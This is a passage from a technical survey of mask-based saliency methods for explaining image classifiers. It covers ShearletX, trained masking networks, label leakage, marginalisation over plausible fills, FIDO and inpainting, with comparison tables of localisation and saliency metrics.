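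Most photographs are largely smooth areas separated by edges, which a few wavelets can represent well. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021), which sets out the theory behind CartoonX, reports that keeping few pixels gives rough, jittery explanations, whereas keeping few wavelets gives simplified, cartoon-like pictures. The smoothness comes from the wavelets, so the mask needs no smoothness penalty.

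CartoonX often left blurry patches that were hard to interpret. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, made two changes. Their method, ShearletX, uses shearlets, which are longer and thinner than wavelets and come in more orientations, so they fit edges better. It also penalises the total brightness of the explanation. If $T$ is the shearlet transform, the objective is

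$$\max_m\; \mathbb{E}_u\big[s\big(T^{-1}(m \odot T(x) + (1 - m) \odot u)\big)\big] - \lambda_1 \|m\|_1 - \lambda_2 \|T^{-1}(m \odot T(x))\|_1$$

The fill $u$ is random noise, but it replaces shearlet coefficients instead of pixels. The last term removes any patch that the classifier doesn't need. The result shows the surviving edges, textures and smooth areas rather than a map of regions. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, ShearletX kept the harp and removed most of the child, although the two overlap.

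The ShearletX paper also proves that masking shearlets can't create new edges. A sharp edge requires large coefficients at fine scales. Where the photograph is flat, these coefficients are close to zero, and multiplying them by a mask value between 0 and 1 can't make them large. An abrupt change in a pixel mask, however, can create an edge even in a clear sky.

The proof applies to idealised images with unlimited resolution, and it covers the explanation shown to the user, not the noisy version the classifier receives during the search. A mask could still mislead without inventing an edge, by keeping only existing edges that happen to resemble something else.

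To check the result on real images, Kolek and colleagues count the edge pixels that appear in the explanation but not in the photograph:

$$\text{hallucination score} = \frac{\#\big(\text{edges in explanation} \setminus \text{edges in image}\big)}{\#\,\text{edges in image}}$$

If a photograph has 2,000 edge pixels and the mask adds 100 new ones, the score is 0.05. On 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, pixel masks without any smoothness constraint had extremely high scores, and one created an artificial barn. Extremal perturbations with an area of 20% scored almost zero. ShearletX scored somewhat higher on average, but its highest scores were far below those of the unconstrained masks. ShearletX therefore allows a few more invented edges than a smooth mask, but it gives much finer detail.

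ShearletX kept more of the class probability than extremal masks did, relative to the image information retained, on all three of the paper's measures of information. The comparison somewhat favours ShearletX, because its objective rewards a high score from a sparse explanation, while an extremal mask must fill a fixed area even if a smaller one would do. The advantage also held at areas of 5% and 10%, so too large an area doesn't fully explain it.

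The extra detail takes more computation. For a 256×256 image, ShearletX has about 3.2 million mask values, or about 49 per pixel. On the small MobileNetV3 network, it took 54.3 seconds per image, compared with 11.6 for extremal perturbations. It also reintroduces penalty weights. Kolek and colleagues generally set $\lambda_1$ to 1 and $\lambda_2$ to 2, but lowered both to 0.5 for the insertion and deletion tests because the usual settings left too few pixels to rank. They note that many other combinations are possible, depending on how sparse the explanation should be.

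## Can a network be trained to produce masks in one pass?

For each image, Meaningful Perturbation takes 300 search steps and RISE runs ResNet50 8,000 times. Both are too slow for live video and need a lot of computation for a large dataset. Dabkowski and Gal instead trained a second network, a masker, to predict the mask. The trained masker needs one forward pass per image and can process more than a hundred 224×224 images a second on a standard graphics card.

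Dabkowski and Gal also expected a masker to produce better masks, because it uses the same weights for every image and so should be less prone to artefacts than a search on a single image. They concede that it could still learn artefacts in theory.

### Dabkowski and Gal's masking network

The masker is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image to a coarse grid of features and then enlarges it again in stages, adding finer features from the earlier layers at each one. The shrinking half is a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, and its weights stay fixed. The user names a class $c$, for which the masker has learned a vector $C_c$. At the coarsest level, it compares this vector with the features $X_{ij}$ at each position:

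$$Y_{ij} = X_{ij}\,\sigma(X_{ij}^{T} C_c)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the comparison into a number between 0 and 1, so features that don't match the class are suppressed. The enlarging half then sharpens this rough localisation into a mask at a quarter of the image's resolution, and interpolation enlarges it to full size.

Training minimises a loss with four terms:

$$L(m) = \lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(m) + \lambda_2 \mathrm{A}(m) - \log s(\Phi(x; m)) + \lambda_3\, s(\Phi(x; 1 - m))^{\lambda_4}$$

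The first two terms use the mask's total variation $\mathrm{TV}$ and average value $\mathrm{A}$ to keep it smooth and small, as in Meaningful Perturbation. The third term is the preservation objective and the fourth is the deletion objective, since $1 - m$ removes the region that $m$ keeps. Here $s$ is the class probability.

For ImageNet, the four settings were 10, 0.001, 5 and 0.3. Because of the exponent of 0.3, training still pushes the masker to remove the remaining evidence when the probability is already small. Lowering the probability from 1% to 0.01% reduces the last term by 0.94, compared with only 0.05 without the exponent.

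Like Meaningful Perturbation, the method needs access to the classifier's internals, but only until training ends.

Dabkowski and Gal found that a masker trained only with correct labels ignored the requested class and always masked the dominant object. They therefore supplied a wrong class in 30% of cases and applied only the area penalty for those cases, so the best output was an empty mask.

They also varied the fill, using a strong blur half the time and a random colour with added noise otherwise. A pattern that disturbs the classifier only against mid-grey stops working when the fill is red or blurred, so the masker can't depend on it. They say this greatly improved the masks, but give no measurements with and without it.

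In "Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers", Dabkowski and Gal trained separate maskers for three classifiers, each on 250,000 ImageNet images. For GoogLeNet, the masker's localisation error was 36.9%, compared with 43.1% for Meaningful Perturbation and 46.3% for a fixed box in the centre of the image. They also introduced a saliency metric that tests whether the classifier recognises a tight crop, with lower scores being better. The masker scored 0.318, compared with 0.415 for excitation backprop and 0.284 for boxes drawn by people.

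A masker can score well on both measures by finding the object. Its encoder, a ResNet-50, can already recognise ImageNet objects before the masker is trained, so the masker could do well by outlining the object whatever evidence the classifier uses. The masks for two classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, were very similar. This may be because the classifiers rely on similar evidence, or because the masks mostly reflect the shared encoder. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that the masker may have biases. They also trained a masker from random weights on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 images. Its masks still showed recognisable objects, but they report only example pictures.

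*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that a masker adds another model whose validity someone has to verify. The masker predicts the effect of a mask instead of measuring it. Running the classifier on the masked image would at least check the predicted effect and take only one more pass.

### Training against many classifiers

Two equally accurate classifiers can use different evidence. Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, imagine a dataset in which every picture consists of two identical copies side by side. One classifier might use only the left copy and another only the right, and a masker trained on either would mark half of the useful pixels. They therefore train the masker and the classifier together:

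1. Update the classifier on original images and on images from which the masker has removed its chosen region. The classifier learns to use whatever evidence the masker missed.
2. Save copies of the classifier at regular intervals, keeping about 30.
3. Pick a copy, choosing the newest half the time, and update the masker so that removing its region leaves that copy as undecided as possible.

They measure indecision by the entropy of the class probabilities, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. Lowering the correct class's probability is easier than raising the entropy, because a small artefact can change the prediction from one breed of dog to another.

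The localisation error was 36.1%, compared with 53.5% for the same masker trained on a fixed classifier. Keeping only the newest classifier instead of a pool gave 36.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from continuing to train the classifier.

A further test suggests that the fixed-classifier masks were full of artefacts. Żołna and colleagues removed the marked regions, filled the holes from nearby pixels with a simple inpainting algorithm, and gave the results to a range of other classifiers. Filling the holes greatly raised accuracy for the fixed-classifier masker, so its masks must have left much of the evidence in place, but it made little difference for the new masker.

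This result contradicts the hope that a trained network would avoid artefacts by itself. But Dabkowski and Gal had reached 36.7% with a fixed ResNet-50. Their masker received the correct class as input, and its training used a preservation objective, a smoothness penalty and varied fills. Żołna and colleagues' baseline had none of these. A masker therefore needs some defence against artefacts, but a pool of classifiers isn't the only one that works.

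*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) tested such choices one at a time, using ResNet-50 and 50,000 held-out ImageNet images. Its masker doesn't receive the class. The table gives localisation errors.

| Masker | Fixed classifier | Pool of classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Best single objective | 39.7% | 34.0% |
| Preservation and deletion together | 35.7% | 33.4% |
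| Both objectives, reading only the classifier's last two blocks | 36.1% | 33.2% |
| The same with a blur fill | 36.2% | 34.2% |
| The same with the Contextual Attention inpainter | 39.4% | 33.6% |
| The same with the DFNet inpainter | 39.6% | 38.7% |

Using both objectives helps much more when the classifier is fixed. Neither inpainter (a generative model that fills a hole to match its surroundings) improved localisation, but DFNet improved the saliency metric for the fixed classifier from 0.04 to −0.03. DFNet also led to smaller masks, which may explain both results, since the metric rewards tight crops but a small mask may not cover the whole object. Phang and colleagues suggest that an inpainter adds little with a pool because those classifiers have already learned to handle masked images, but that doesn't explain the result for the fixed classifier.

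The masker needed very little training data. With ten images from each of the 1,000 classes, the pool version had an error of 38.5%, which is 0.7 points worse than a masker trained for equally few steps on the full dataset and 2.7 points worse than the fully trained one. Training on 125 images from each of only 100 classes gave a worse result, even though it used more images in total, so variety mattered more than quantity. The masker was only a two-layer network on top of the classifier's features, which suggests that those features already contain most of the information about where the object is. Phang and colleagues take this as a reason to reconsider the metrics as well as the methods.

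They also warn that a masker trained against a pool of classifiers may be unsuitable for explaining one particular classifier, because it marks everything that any classifier could use. If a classifier recognises polar bears only by the snow, the masker would probably mark the bear too, which would hide the classifier's reliance on snow.

### A mask for every class

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, trained a masker that returns a separate mask for every class in one pass and works with photographs that contain several labelled objects. During training, they merged the masks of all the labelled classes by taking the highest value at each pixel. The classifier should recognise those classes from the region this merged mask keeps and give an uncertain prediction from the rest. Each labelled class's mask must stay between a minimum and a maximum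 area, and penalties discourage rough masks and masks for absent classes.

They tested whether the masks are specific to their class by applying the "cat" and "dog" masks to photographs containing each animal and recording VGG-16's average probability for that animal. With a good method, the probability is high under the matching mask and low under the other.

| Method | Cat photos, cat mask | Cat photos, dog mask | Dog photos, dog mask | Dog photos, cat mask |
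|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalder and colleagues | 60.6% | 6.3% | 57.6% | 5.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 43.7% | 9.0% | 41.9% | 8.2% |
| RISE | 49.6% | 41.9% | 45.1% | 23.7% |
| Dabkowski and Gal's loss | 72.6% | 59.2% | 61.2% | 57.6% |

The new masker separates the classes best, but it was trained on almost exactly what the test measures, with the same constant fill. The last row tests Dabkowski and Gal's loss with Stalder and colleagues' architecture, because Stalder and colleagues couldn't retrain the original network for several labels per image.

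On VOC07 with VGG-16, the masks agreed with human outlines on 74.6% of pixels, the highest rate of any method tested. On COCO, they agreed on 69.9%, slightly below the 70.4% for a mask that removes the entire image.

Some evidence suggests that the masks follow the classifier's mistakes. In one photograph without a bottle, VGG-16 gave "bottle" a probability above 60%, and the bottle mask was also among the strongest. In a few other cases, the strongest mask belonged to a class that the classifier didn't favour. Stalder and colleagues suggest that the masker may have learned to detect those objects better than the classifier. If so, the masker's map no longer explains the classifier. Training the masker on the true labels instead of the classifier's predictions makes this more likely.

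The masker took 8 seconds for 210 VOC07 images, compared with about 75 minutes for RISE and almost six hours for extremal perturbations. Training took up to 12 hours. Including 12 hours of training, the masker is faster overall than extremal perturbations after about 420 images and faster than RISE after about 2,000.

### Maskers for transformers

Recent trained maskers often build on large pretrained networks. *P-TAME* (2025) trains only a small attention mechanism, which combines the features of a separate, frozen classifier into a mask for each class. Because the features come from this separate classifier, the masker doesn't have to fit the architecture of the model it explains and can be used with transformers. It is also trained on the class that the explained model predicts, which avoids the problem with true labels.

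*Learn to Rank* (2026) explains a frozen vision transformer. It takes features from four layers of another pretrained transformer, combines them with a learned vector for the requested class, and decodes the result into a full-resolution map. It trains on approximations of the deletion and insertion curves, so its scores on those tests need the same caution as iGOS++'s insertion score.

A separate network for producing masks may not be the best option for transformers. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) uses arithmetic on model weights to transfer the ability to produce maps from one transformer to another. In 37 of 40 comparisons, the resulting maps agreed better with the reference maps than those from a one-pass explainer did.

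### Can the mask give the answer away?

A masker sees the whole image before it chooses which pixels to keep, so its choice can reveal the class even if those pixels contain no evidence for it. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that this can happen when a masker trains together with a new predictor that sees only the masked image. Two well-known methods, L2X and INVASE, train their maskers this way.

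Suppose that every photograph shows a cat or a dog in the middle, equally often, and that the corners show the same blank wall. The masker recognises the animal and keeps the left corner for "cat" and the right corner for "dog". The predictor soon learns that a visible left corner means "cat", and it is right every time. An honest mask would keep the animal's face, but that takes more area. Let a corner cover 1% of the image and a face 10%, and let the objective be the log-probability of the correct class minus the area:

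| Mask | Predictor trained with the masker | Predictor trained on random masks |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0 − 0.01 = −0.01 | −0.69 − 0.01 = −0.70 |
| Face | 0 − 0.10 = −0.10 | 0 − 0.10 = −0.10 |

With joint training, the corner scores higher than the face, and a stronger area penalty widens the gap. The last column shows the remedy from Jethani and colleagues, who train the predictor on masks that keep each pixel with probability 0.5, independently of the picture. The left corner is then visible equally often for cats and dogs, so the predictor learns to assign each a probability of 0.5 when shown a blank corner. This gives the corner a log-probability of $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, and the face now scores higher.

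EVAL-X uses such a predictor to check masks from other methods, and REAL-X uses one to train its own masker. On the MNIST handwritten digits, L2X kept a single pixel per image and its predictor was still 96.0% accurate. EVAL-X was 11.4% accurate on the same pixels, about the same as guessing. With REAL-X's masks, its own predictor was 93.8% accurate and EVAL-X was 86.7% accurate. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' masks on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

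The proof doesn't cover maskers trained against a frozen classifier, such as Dabkowski and Gal's. A frozen classifier can't learn that a lone left corner means "cat", so the masker can exploit only patterns the classifier already responds to, which are the familiar artefacts. Jethani and colleagues instead criticise these methods because masked images are out-of-distribution inputs. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) likewise associates encoding with joint training, and artefacts with classifiers trained on natural images. In Żołna and colleagues' method, the classifier does learn from masked images, but the masker is trained to confuse it, so giving away the class would be counterproductive.

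In these experiments, REAL-X's predictor learns from the labels, so the masks show which pixels predict the label. These may differ from the pixels an existing classifier uses, which limits REAL-X as a method for explaining that classifier.

Later work made the objection more precise. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines label leakage as occurring when knowing which features the masker selected changes the label probabilities beyond what the selected values imply. The blank corner implies a probability of 0.5 for "cat", but knowing that the masker chose the left corner raises it to 1. Jethani and colleagues had also shown that joint training can omit a feature whose value only determines which other features matter. *Hide&Seek* (2026) calls these switch features and finds that L2X and INVASE can still leak information under looser assumptions than the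 original proof required.

Leakage can also come from giving the method the true class. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that the features such a method selects can predict that class better on average than the whole input does, which is impossible for a method that receives only the input. This matters for localisation and accuracy tests that compare maskers given the correct class, such as Dabkowski and Gal's, with maskers that aren't.

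EVAL-X doesn't detect every code either. For each text, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) selected the words most strongly associated with the label a classifier had predicted. The selection used nothing else about the classifier, yet ten words per film review gave an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7%. Unlike a blank corner, these words are real evidence for the label, so a predictor trained on random masks can use them. An image masker could do the same by recognising a cat and keeping its most typical patch, even if the classifier had relied on something else.

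## What does it mean to replace a region with plausible content?

A better mask doesn't change what replaces the masked region. Filling the region with grey shows how the classifier's score reacts to a grey patch. Most people who look at a saliency map instead want to know what score the classifier would give, on average, if it had not seen the region at all.

### Averaging over the possible contents

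Let $x_R$ be the pixels in a region $R$ and $x_{\setminus R}$ the rest of the picture. The score without the region is then

$$s(x_{\setminus R}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_R' \sim p(x_R \mid x_{\setminus R})}\big[\, s(x_{\setminus R},\, x_R') \,\big]$$

The distribution $p(x_R \mid x_{\setminus R})$ describes what could plausibly be in the region $R$, given the rest of the picture. We can estimate the score by drawing many fills from this distribution, running the classifier on each completed picture and averaging the results. Statisticians call this marginalising over the region.

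In an invented example, a classifier gives a photograph of a bird a score of 0.95 for its species before a mask covers the bird's head. Given the visible body, 80% of the plausible fills restore a head and score 0.9, while the other 20% show leaves or sky and score 0.3. The average is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$, a drop of 0.17. A grey patch over the same head gives a score of 0.35, a drop of 0.60.

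The smaller drop is an average of a 0.05 drop for the fills with a head and a 0.65 drop for those without one, so it doesn't mean that the classifier ignores the head. A head is easy to predict from a bird's body, so hiding it removes little information. The marginalised drop therefore measures how much a region adds to what its surroundings already show, whereas the grey patch's drop combines the loss of the head with the effect of the patch.

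Covert and colleagues argue that marginalising in this way is the only removal method consistent with the standard axioms of probability. If the classifier's scores were the true class probabilities, the average would be exactly the probability of the class given the visible pixels. Grey and blurred fills do not guarantee this. The scores are imperfect and nobody knows the distribution of natural images, so a method can only approximate this average.

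The number of fills also matters. A single fill of the bird's head gives a score of 0.9 or 0.3, not the average of 0.78. Even with ten fills, the standard error of the average is about 0.076, nearly half the drop of 0.17.

### Prediction difference analysis

*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) applied marginalisation to image networks. It built on prediction difference analysis, a 2008 method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko that drew each missing feature independently of the others. Independence is a crude approximation for images, because a pixel's colour depends heavily on its neighbours.

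Zintgraf and colleagues assume that a pixel depends mainly on a small neighbourhood and that this dependence is the same everywhere in the picture. A single model of small patches can then supply the fills for every position. They used a multivariate Gaussian, which describes each pixel's average value and how the pixels vary together. The procedure is:

1. Choose a 10×10 patch and place a 14×14 patch around it.
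2. Draw ten fills for the inner patch from the Gaussian, conditioned on the pixels in the surrounding border.
3. Run the classifier on the ten completed pictures and average the class probability.
4. Compare this average with the original probability and credit the difference to every pixel in the inner patch.
5. Repeat for every position of the patch. Each pixel's saliency is the average over all the patches that contained it.

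The comparison in step 4 uses odds instead of probabilities:

$$\text{WE} = \log_2 \frac{p}{1-p} - \log_2 \frac{\bar{p}}{1-\bar{p}}$$

where $p$ is the original probability and $\bar{p}$ the average with the patch hidden. This is the weight of evidence, in bits. For the bird's head it is 2.4 bits with the plausible fills and 5.1 bits with the grey patch. A negative value means that hiding the patch makes the classifier more confident, so the patch was evidence against the class. In a photograph of a cockatoo, for example, GoogLeNet treated the face as evidence for "cockatoo" and parts of the body as evidence against it. Zintgraf and colleagues think the body probably counted towards the network's second choice, "white wolf".

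To see whether conditioning on the border matters, they also filled each patch with content from the same position in other photographs. The resulting maps were less concentrated on the object and, in a picture of a saxophone, gave too much importance to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. They based this on a few example maps and did not measure it.

The method is very slow. On a graphics card, one map took an average of 20 minutes for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG. Zhou and Kainz (2018), in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, put the number of fills at 501,760 for a 224×224 image, roughly sixty times the number of masks RISE uses for ResNet50. They estimated that just running VGG-16 on the filled images would take about 172 minutes for each input image on their hardware.

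They save time by averaging inside the network instead of at its output. They first replace the ordinary average of the probabilities with a normalised geometric mean, which is equivalent to averaging the raw class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. With only two classes, the bird's average would change from 0.78 to 0.83. They then move the averaging to earlier layers, which is exact for linear layers, so that the later layers run only once per patch. Their method is up to ten times as fast. However, an average taken close to the input describes a blend of the fills, and a blend of "head" and "no head" may not resemble either one.

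The Gaussian is also a poor model of photographs, as Zhou and Kainz point out. It ignores everything beyond the border, which is only two pixels wide when the small patch is centered in the large one. That may be enough to continue a stretch of sky, but not to infer that a head belongs above a bird's body. Zintgraf and colleagues expected better generative models to improve the results but require considerable computation.

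Even with a perfect fill, prediction difference analysis would miss the cat's two ears, because it hides one patch at a time.

### FIDO: sampled masks with an inpainter

In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018), Chang, Creager and colleagues combined marginalisation with the search for a mask. Their method is called FIDO, short for "fill in the dropout region", where dropout means randomly switching off parts of a network during training. FIDO can hide separate regions at the same time, and it runs the classifier on promising masks instead of on every position in turn.

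FIDO doesn't adjust a mask directly. It learns a keep-probability $\theta_u$ for each pixel $u$:

1. Set every keep-probability to 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of masks. In each one, pixel $u$ is 1 with probability $\theta_u$ and otherwise 0.
3. Fill the holes in each masked picture with an inpainter.
4. Run the classifier on the filled pictures and compute the objective, which combines the class score with a penalty on area.
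5. Adjust the keep-probabilities by gradient descent to improve the average result, and draw new masks.
6. After 300 batches, use the keep-probabilities as the saliency map.

The difficulty is in step 5. A coin flip has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in $\theta_u$ usually leaves its outcome unchanged. FIDO therefore computes gradients through the Concrete distribution, a smooth substitute for the coin flip:

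$$m_u = \sigma\!\left( \frac{1}{T}\left[ \log\frac{\theta_u}{1-\theta_u} + \log\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} \right] \right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ maps its input to the same range, and $T$ is the temperature, which Chang and colleagues set to 0.1. If $\theta_u$ is 0.6, a draw of $\varepsilon = 0.7$ gives a mask value of almost 1, and a draw of 0.3 gives about 0.01. The result is nearly always close to 0 or 1, but it changes smoothly with $\theta_u$, so the search can use its gradient. The gradients are slightly biased because the substitute only approximates a coin flip.

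An inpainter needs binary masks because its input is a picture and a map of which pixels are missing. The Contextual Attention inpainter, which Agarwal and Nguyen also used under the name DeepFill-v1, accepts only binary masks, so a mask value of 0.3 has no clear meaning. If the inpainter treats a faded pixel as visible, it will use what remains of the object to fill the region it is meant to replace. If it treats the pixel as missing, blending its fill with 30% of the original leaves a faint trace of the object in the picture. Marginalising also needs binary masks, since it compares the classifier's output when a region is observed with its output when that region is unobserved.

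Binary masks also prevent a trick that Meaningful Perturbation allows, fading thousands of pixels by a few per cent each. A binary mask can still remove scattered single pixels, but a good inpainter will often replace each one with something close to its original colour, so removing them has little effect on the score.

### The objective and the fills

Chang and colleagues define the deletion and preservation objectives as averages over the sampled masks. With 1 for a kept pixel and 0 for a removed one, they are

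$$\text{deletion:}\quad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \theta}\big[\, s(\Phi(x; m)) + \lambda \|1 - m\|_1 \,\big]$$

$$\text{preservation:}\quad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \theta}\big[ -s(\Phi(x; m)) + \lambda \|m\|_1 \,\big]$$

where $s$ is the log-odds of the class, $\log p - \log(1-p)$. The published formulas have the two area penalties the other way round, although the paper also uses 1 for a kept pixel. This appears to be a slip. Read literally, the preservation objective would penalise every removed pixel, so keeping the whole picture would cost nothing.

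Chang and colleagues use preservation in their main experiments. They found more artefacts with deletion, especially when the fill was a plain average colour. They suspect that deletion is too easy, because a pattern can lower the score by raising any of the 999 other ImageNet classes, whereas in preservation it has to support one particular class. Agarwal and Nguyen dispute the choice of preservation.

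"Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation" compares six fills. Three ignore the surrounding pixels: the average colour, a blurred copy of the image, and random noise. The other three depend on the pixels that remain visible. "Local" averages the visible pixels in a 15×15 window. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a network that completes the image from a compressed description of it. Contextual Attention (CA) is a generative adversarial network, trained to produce content that a second network can't distinguish from real images.

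A test on 1,000 photographs with randomly removed pixels supports using the two stronger generative models, the VAE and CA. Random gaps shouldn't remove much evidence for the class, so a good fill should keep the class's probability high. Both models did this consistently better than the other four fills. This matters for FIDO because its first masks remove about half of the picture at random.

Not every newer inpainter would suit these masks. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, fills isolated pixels poorly, so the paper uses 16-pixel patches instead. When more than half the picture is missing, the model often adds another object.

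FIDO also doesn't fully carry out the averaging in the marginalisation formula. It uses one fill for each mask, and the CA inpainter returns a single picture. With the VAE, Chang and colleagues got better results from the network's average prediction than from random samples. New masks at each step produce some variety, but an inpainter that always restores the bird's head would give a drop of 0.05, not 0.17. Covert and colleagues therefore classify FIDO's fill as "generative model" and keep "marginalize" for methods that take an average, such as prediction difference analysis.

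### Small maps that miss the box

Chang and colleagues tested the maps on ResNet with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Lower is better for both measures.

| Map | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 59.7% | 1.029 |
| Centred box, half the image | 46.9% | 0.414 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.9% | 0.433 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's masker | 47.8% | 0.076 |
| FIDO, average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
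| FIDO, blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| FIDO, random noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| FIDO, local average | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| FIDO, VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| FIDO, CA | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| Boxes drawn by people | 0.0% | 0.392 |

FIDO with the CA inpainter (FIDO-CA) scores best on the saliency metric, ahead even of the boxes drawn by people. But its localisation error is about ten points higher than that of a centred box placed without regard to the image, and higher than FIDO's error with any other fill.

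Chang and colleagues explain that FIDO-CA marks only the few pixels the classifier needs, so its maps needn't match the large boxes people draw around whole objects. Suppose a map marks only the bird's head, and the box around the head covers 20% of the box around the bird. The overlap score is then 0.2, well below the 0.5 needed for a success, although the map may correctly mark the pixels the classifier needs.

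In another of their measurements, on 1,971 images, FIDO-CA's maps had a smaller share outside the human box than those of any other fill. This suggests that they failed the localisation test mainly because they cover too little of the object, rather than because they mark the background.

FIDO-CA's low saliency metric is good evidence that it finds small regions that are enough for a confident prediction, but weaker evidence that the classifier relied on those regions in the original photograph, where it could also have used other parts of the object.

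The maps can also include useful surroundings. In a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, FIDO-CA highlighted part of the net around the fish, which Dabkowski and Gal's masker left out. Chang and colleagues suggest the net is relevant to the prediction. That would be plausible if many tench in the training photographs appear with nets, but one example can't establish it.

They also removed pixels in order of saliency and filled the gaps with the CA inpainter. FIDO-CA needed the fewest pixels to lower the class score by a given amount, but the test may favour it because both use the same inpainter.

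### Which change made the difference?

FIDO-CA differs from Meaningful Perturbation in both the search and the fill. To separate the effects of these two differences, Chang and colleagues ran Meaningful Perturbation with the CA inpainter and FIDO with the older fills. Meaningful Perturbation's mask is continuous, so they had to threshold it before the inpainter could use it. They tried eight thresholds on 1,000 images.

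| Search | Fill | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful Perturbation | Blur | 61.3% | 1.097 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Random noise | 55.0% | 0.912 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | CA, threshold 0.1 | 90.2% | 1.426 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | CA, threshold 0.3 | 79.1% | 0.535 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | CA, threshold 0.4 | 57.5% | 0.595 |
| FIDO | Blur | 48.7% | 0.763 |
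| FIDO | Random noise | 53.3% | 0.784 |
| FIDO | CA | 52.1% | −0.092 |

Changing the search but keeping the blur fill improves the saliency metric from 1.097 to 0.763. Adding only the inpainter improves it to 0.535 at the best threshold, but makes it worse at a threshold of 0.1. Making both changes improves it to −0.092, so the inpainter helps much more when the search produces binary masks from the start. If anything, the comparison favors Meaningful Perturbation, because 0.535 comes from the threshold that scored best on the test images themselves.

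The instability across thresholds is unsurprising, because the mask is continuous and many of its values may be close together. A small change in the threshold can then add or remove a large area, and the inpainter produces a very different picture.

FIDO still needs some of the older measures against artefacts. Chang and colleagues learn the keep-probabilities on a 56×56 grid and enlarge it, because at full resolution even FIDO-CA left small artefacts outside the object. They omit the total-variation penalty from most experiments because a strong one can erase real evidence, but they found that including the penalty reduced artefacts further. The weight of the area penalty also matters, because every method they tried produced artefacts when it was too low. Batches of fewer than four masks gave poor maps, probably because the gradients were too noisy. With their usual settings, one map takes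 about a minute on one graphics card, which is far faster than prediction difference analysis but too slow for live use.

Chang and colleagues say that the inpainter's quality limits the method, and they expect FIDO to improve as generative models do. In slides about the work, they call parts of images "a blunt tool for explanation" and say that a method should probably offer several explanations. Having several would help with the cat detector that needs only one ear.

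A better inpainter can also make removal harder. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried to remove three rose hips from a photograph using LaMa, a more recent inpainter. The mask left thin traces of the fruit visible at its edges, and LaMa rebuilt the rose hips from them. When they widened the mask to cover these traces, LaMa filled the space with background.

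## Does an inpainter improve existing methods, and what should it fill?

FIDO combines an inpainter with its own way of searching for masks, so its results don't show how an inpainter would affect the older methods. Agarwal and Nguyen tested this more directly by making maps with sliding occlusion, LIME and a simplified Meaningful Perturbation, once with each method's usual fill and once with an inpainter.

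They used two ResNet-50 classifiers, one for ImageNet and one for Places365, a dataset of scenes. For each classifier, they picked 2,000 photographs that it labelled correctly. They generated the fills with DeepFill-v1, the same inpainter as in FIDO-CA, trained on the classifier's own dataset. Using DeepFill-v2 instead didn't significantly change the overall results.

Sliding occlusion and LIME are simple to adapt. The program passes each picture and mask to the inpainter and fills the hole with the result instead of grey. DeepFill-v1 takes about 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics card, so filling all 4,356 positions of the sliding patch could take about 15 minutes per map.

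### A simpler Meaningful Perturbation

Agarwal and Nguyen first put the inpainter into the original Meaningful Perturbation, but the maps didn't become more accurate. They give no figures for this. They blame the instability of the search, and the penalties on area and roughness, which shape the mask so strongly that the content of the fill has little influence. Their replacement, MP2, drops both penalties, the random jitter and the fixed number of steps:

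1. Start with a 28×28 mask that removes nothing.
2. Compute the gradient for every cell of the mask.
3. Remove the two cells with the largest gradients.
4. Repeat until the class probability has fallen to chance, which is 0.001 for ImageNet and 0.003 for Places365.

Each cell is either kept or removed, so the inpainter gets the binary mask it needs and nobody has to choose a threshold.

MP2 keeps the blur as its usual fill, which often prevents the search from reaching its stopping point. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 photographs completely, the mean probability of the correct class was still 0.32. So for some pictures the mask grows until it covers everything, which makes the map useless.

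### How much evidence does each fill remove?

To compare the fills themselves, they used a segmentation network to outline the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, filled the outline in four ways, and ran another classifier, Inception-v3, on the results.

| Fill inside the bird's outline | Photographs still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original bird | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
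| DeepFill-v1 | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

According to the paper's summary of its findings, blurred and greyed photographs are three times more recognisable than inpainted ones. This is true of blur, but the ratio for grey is only 1.5.

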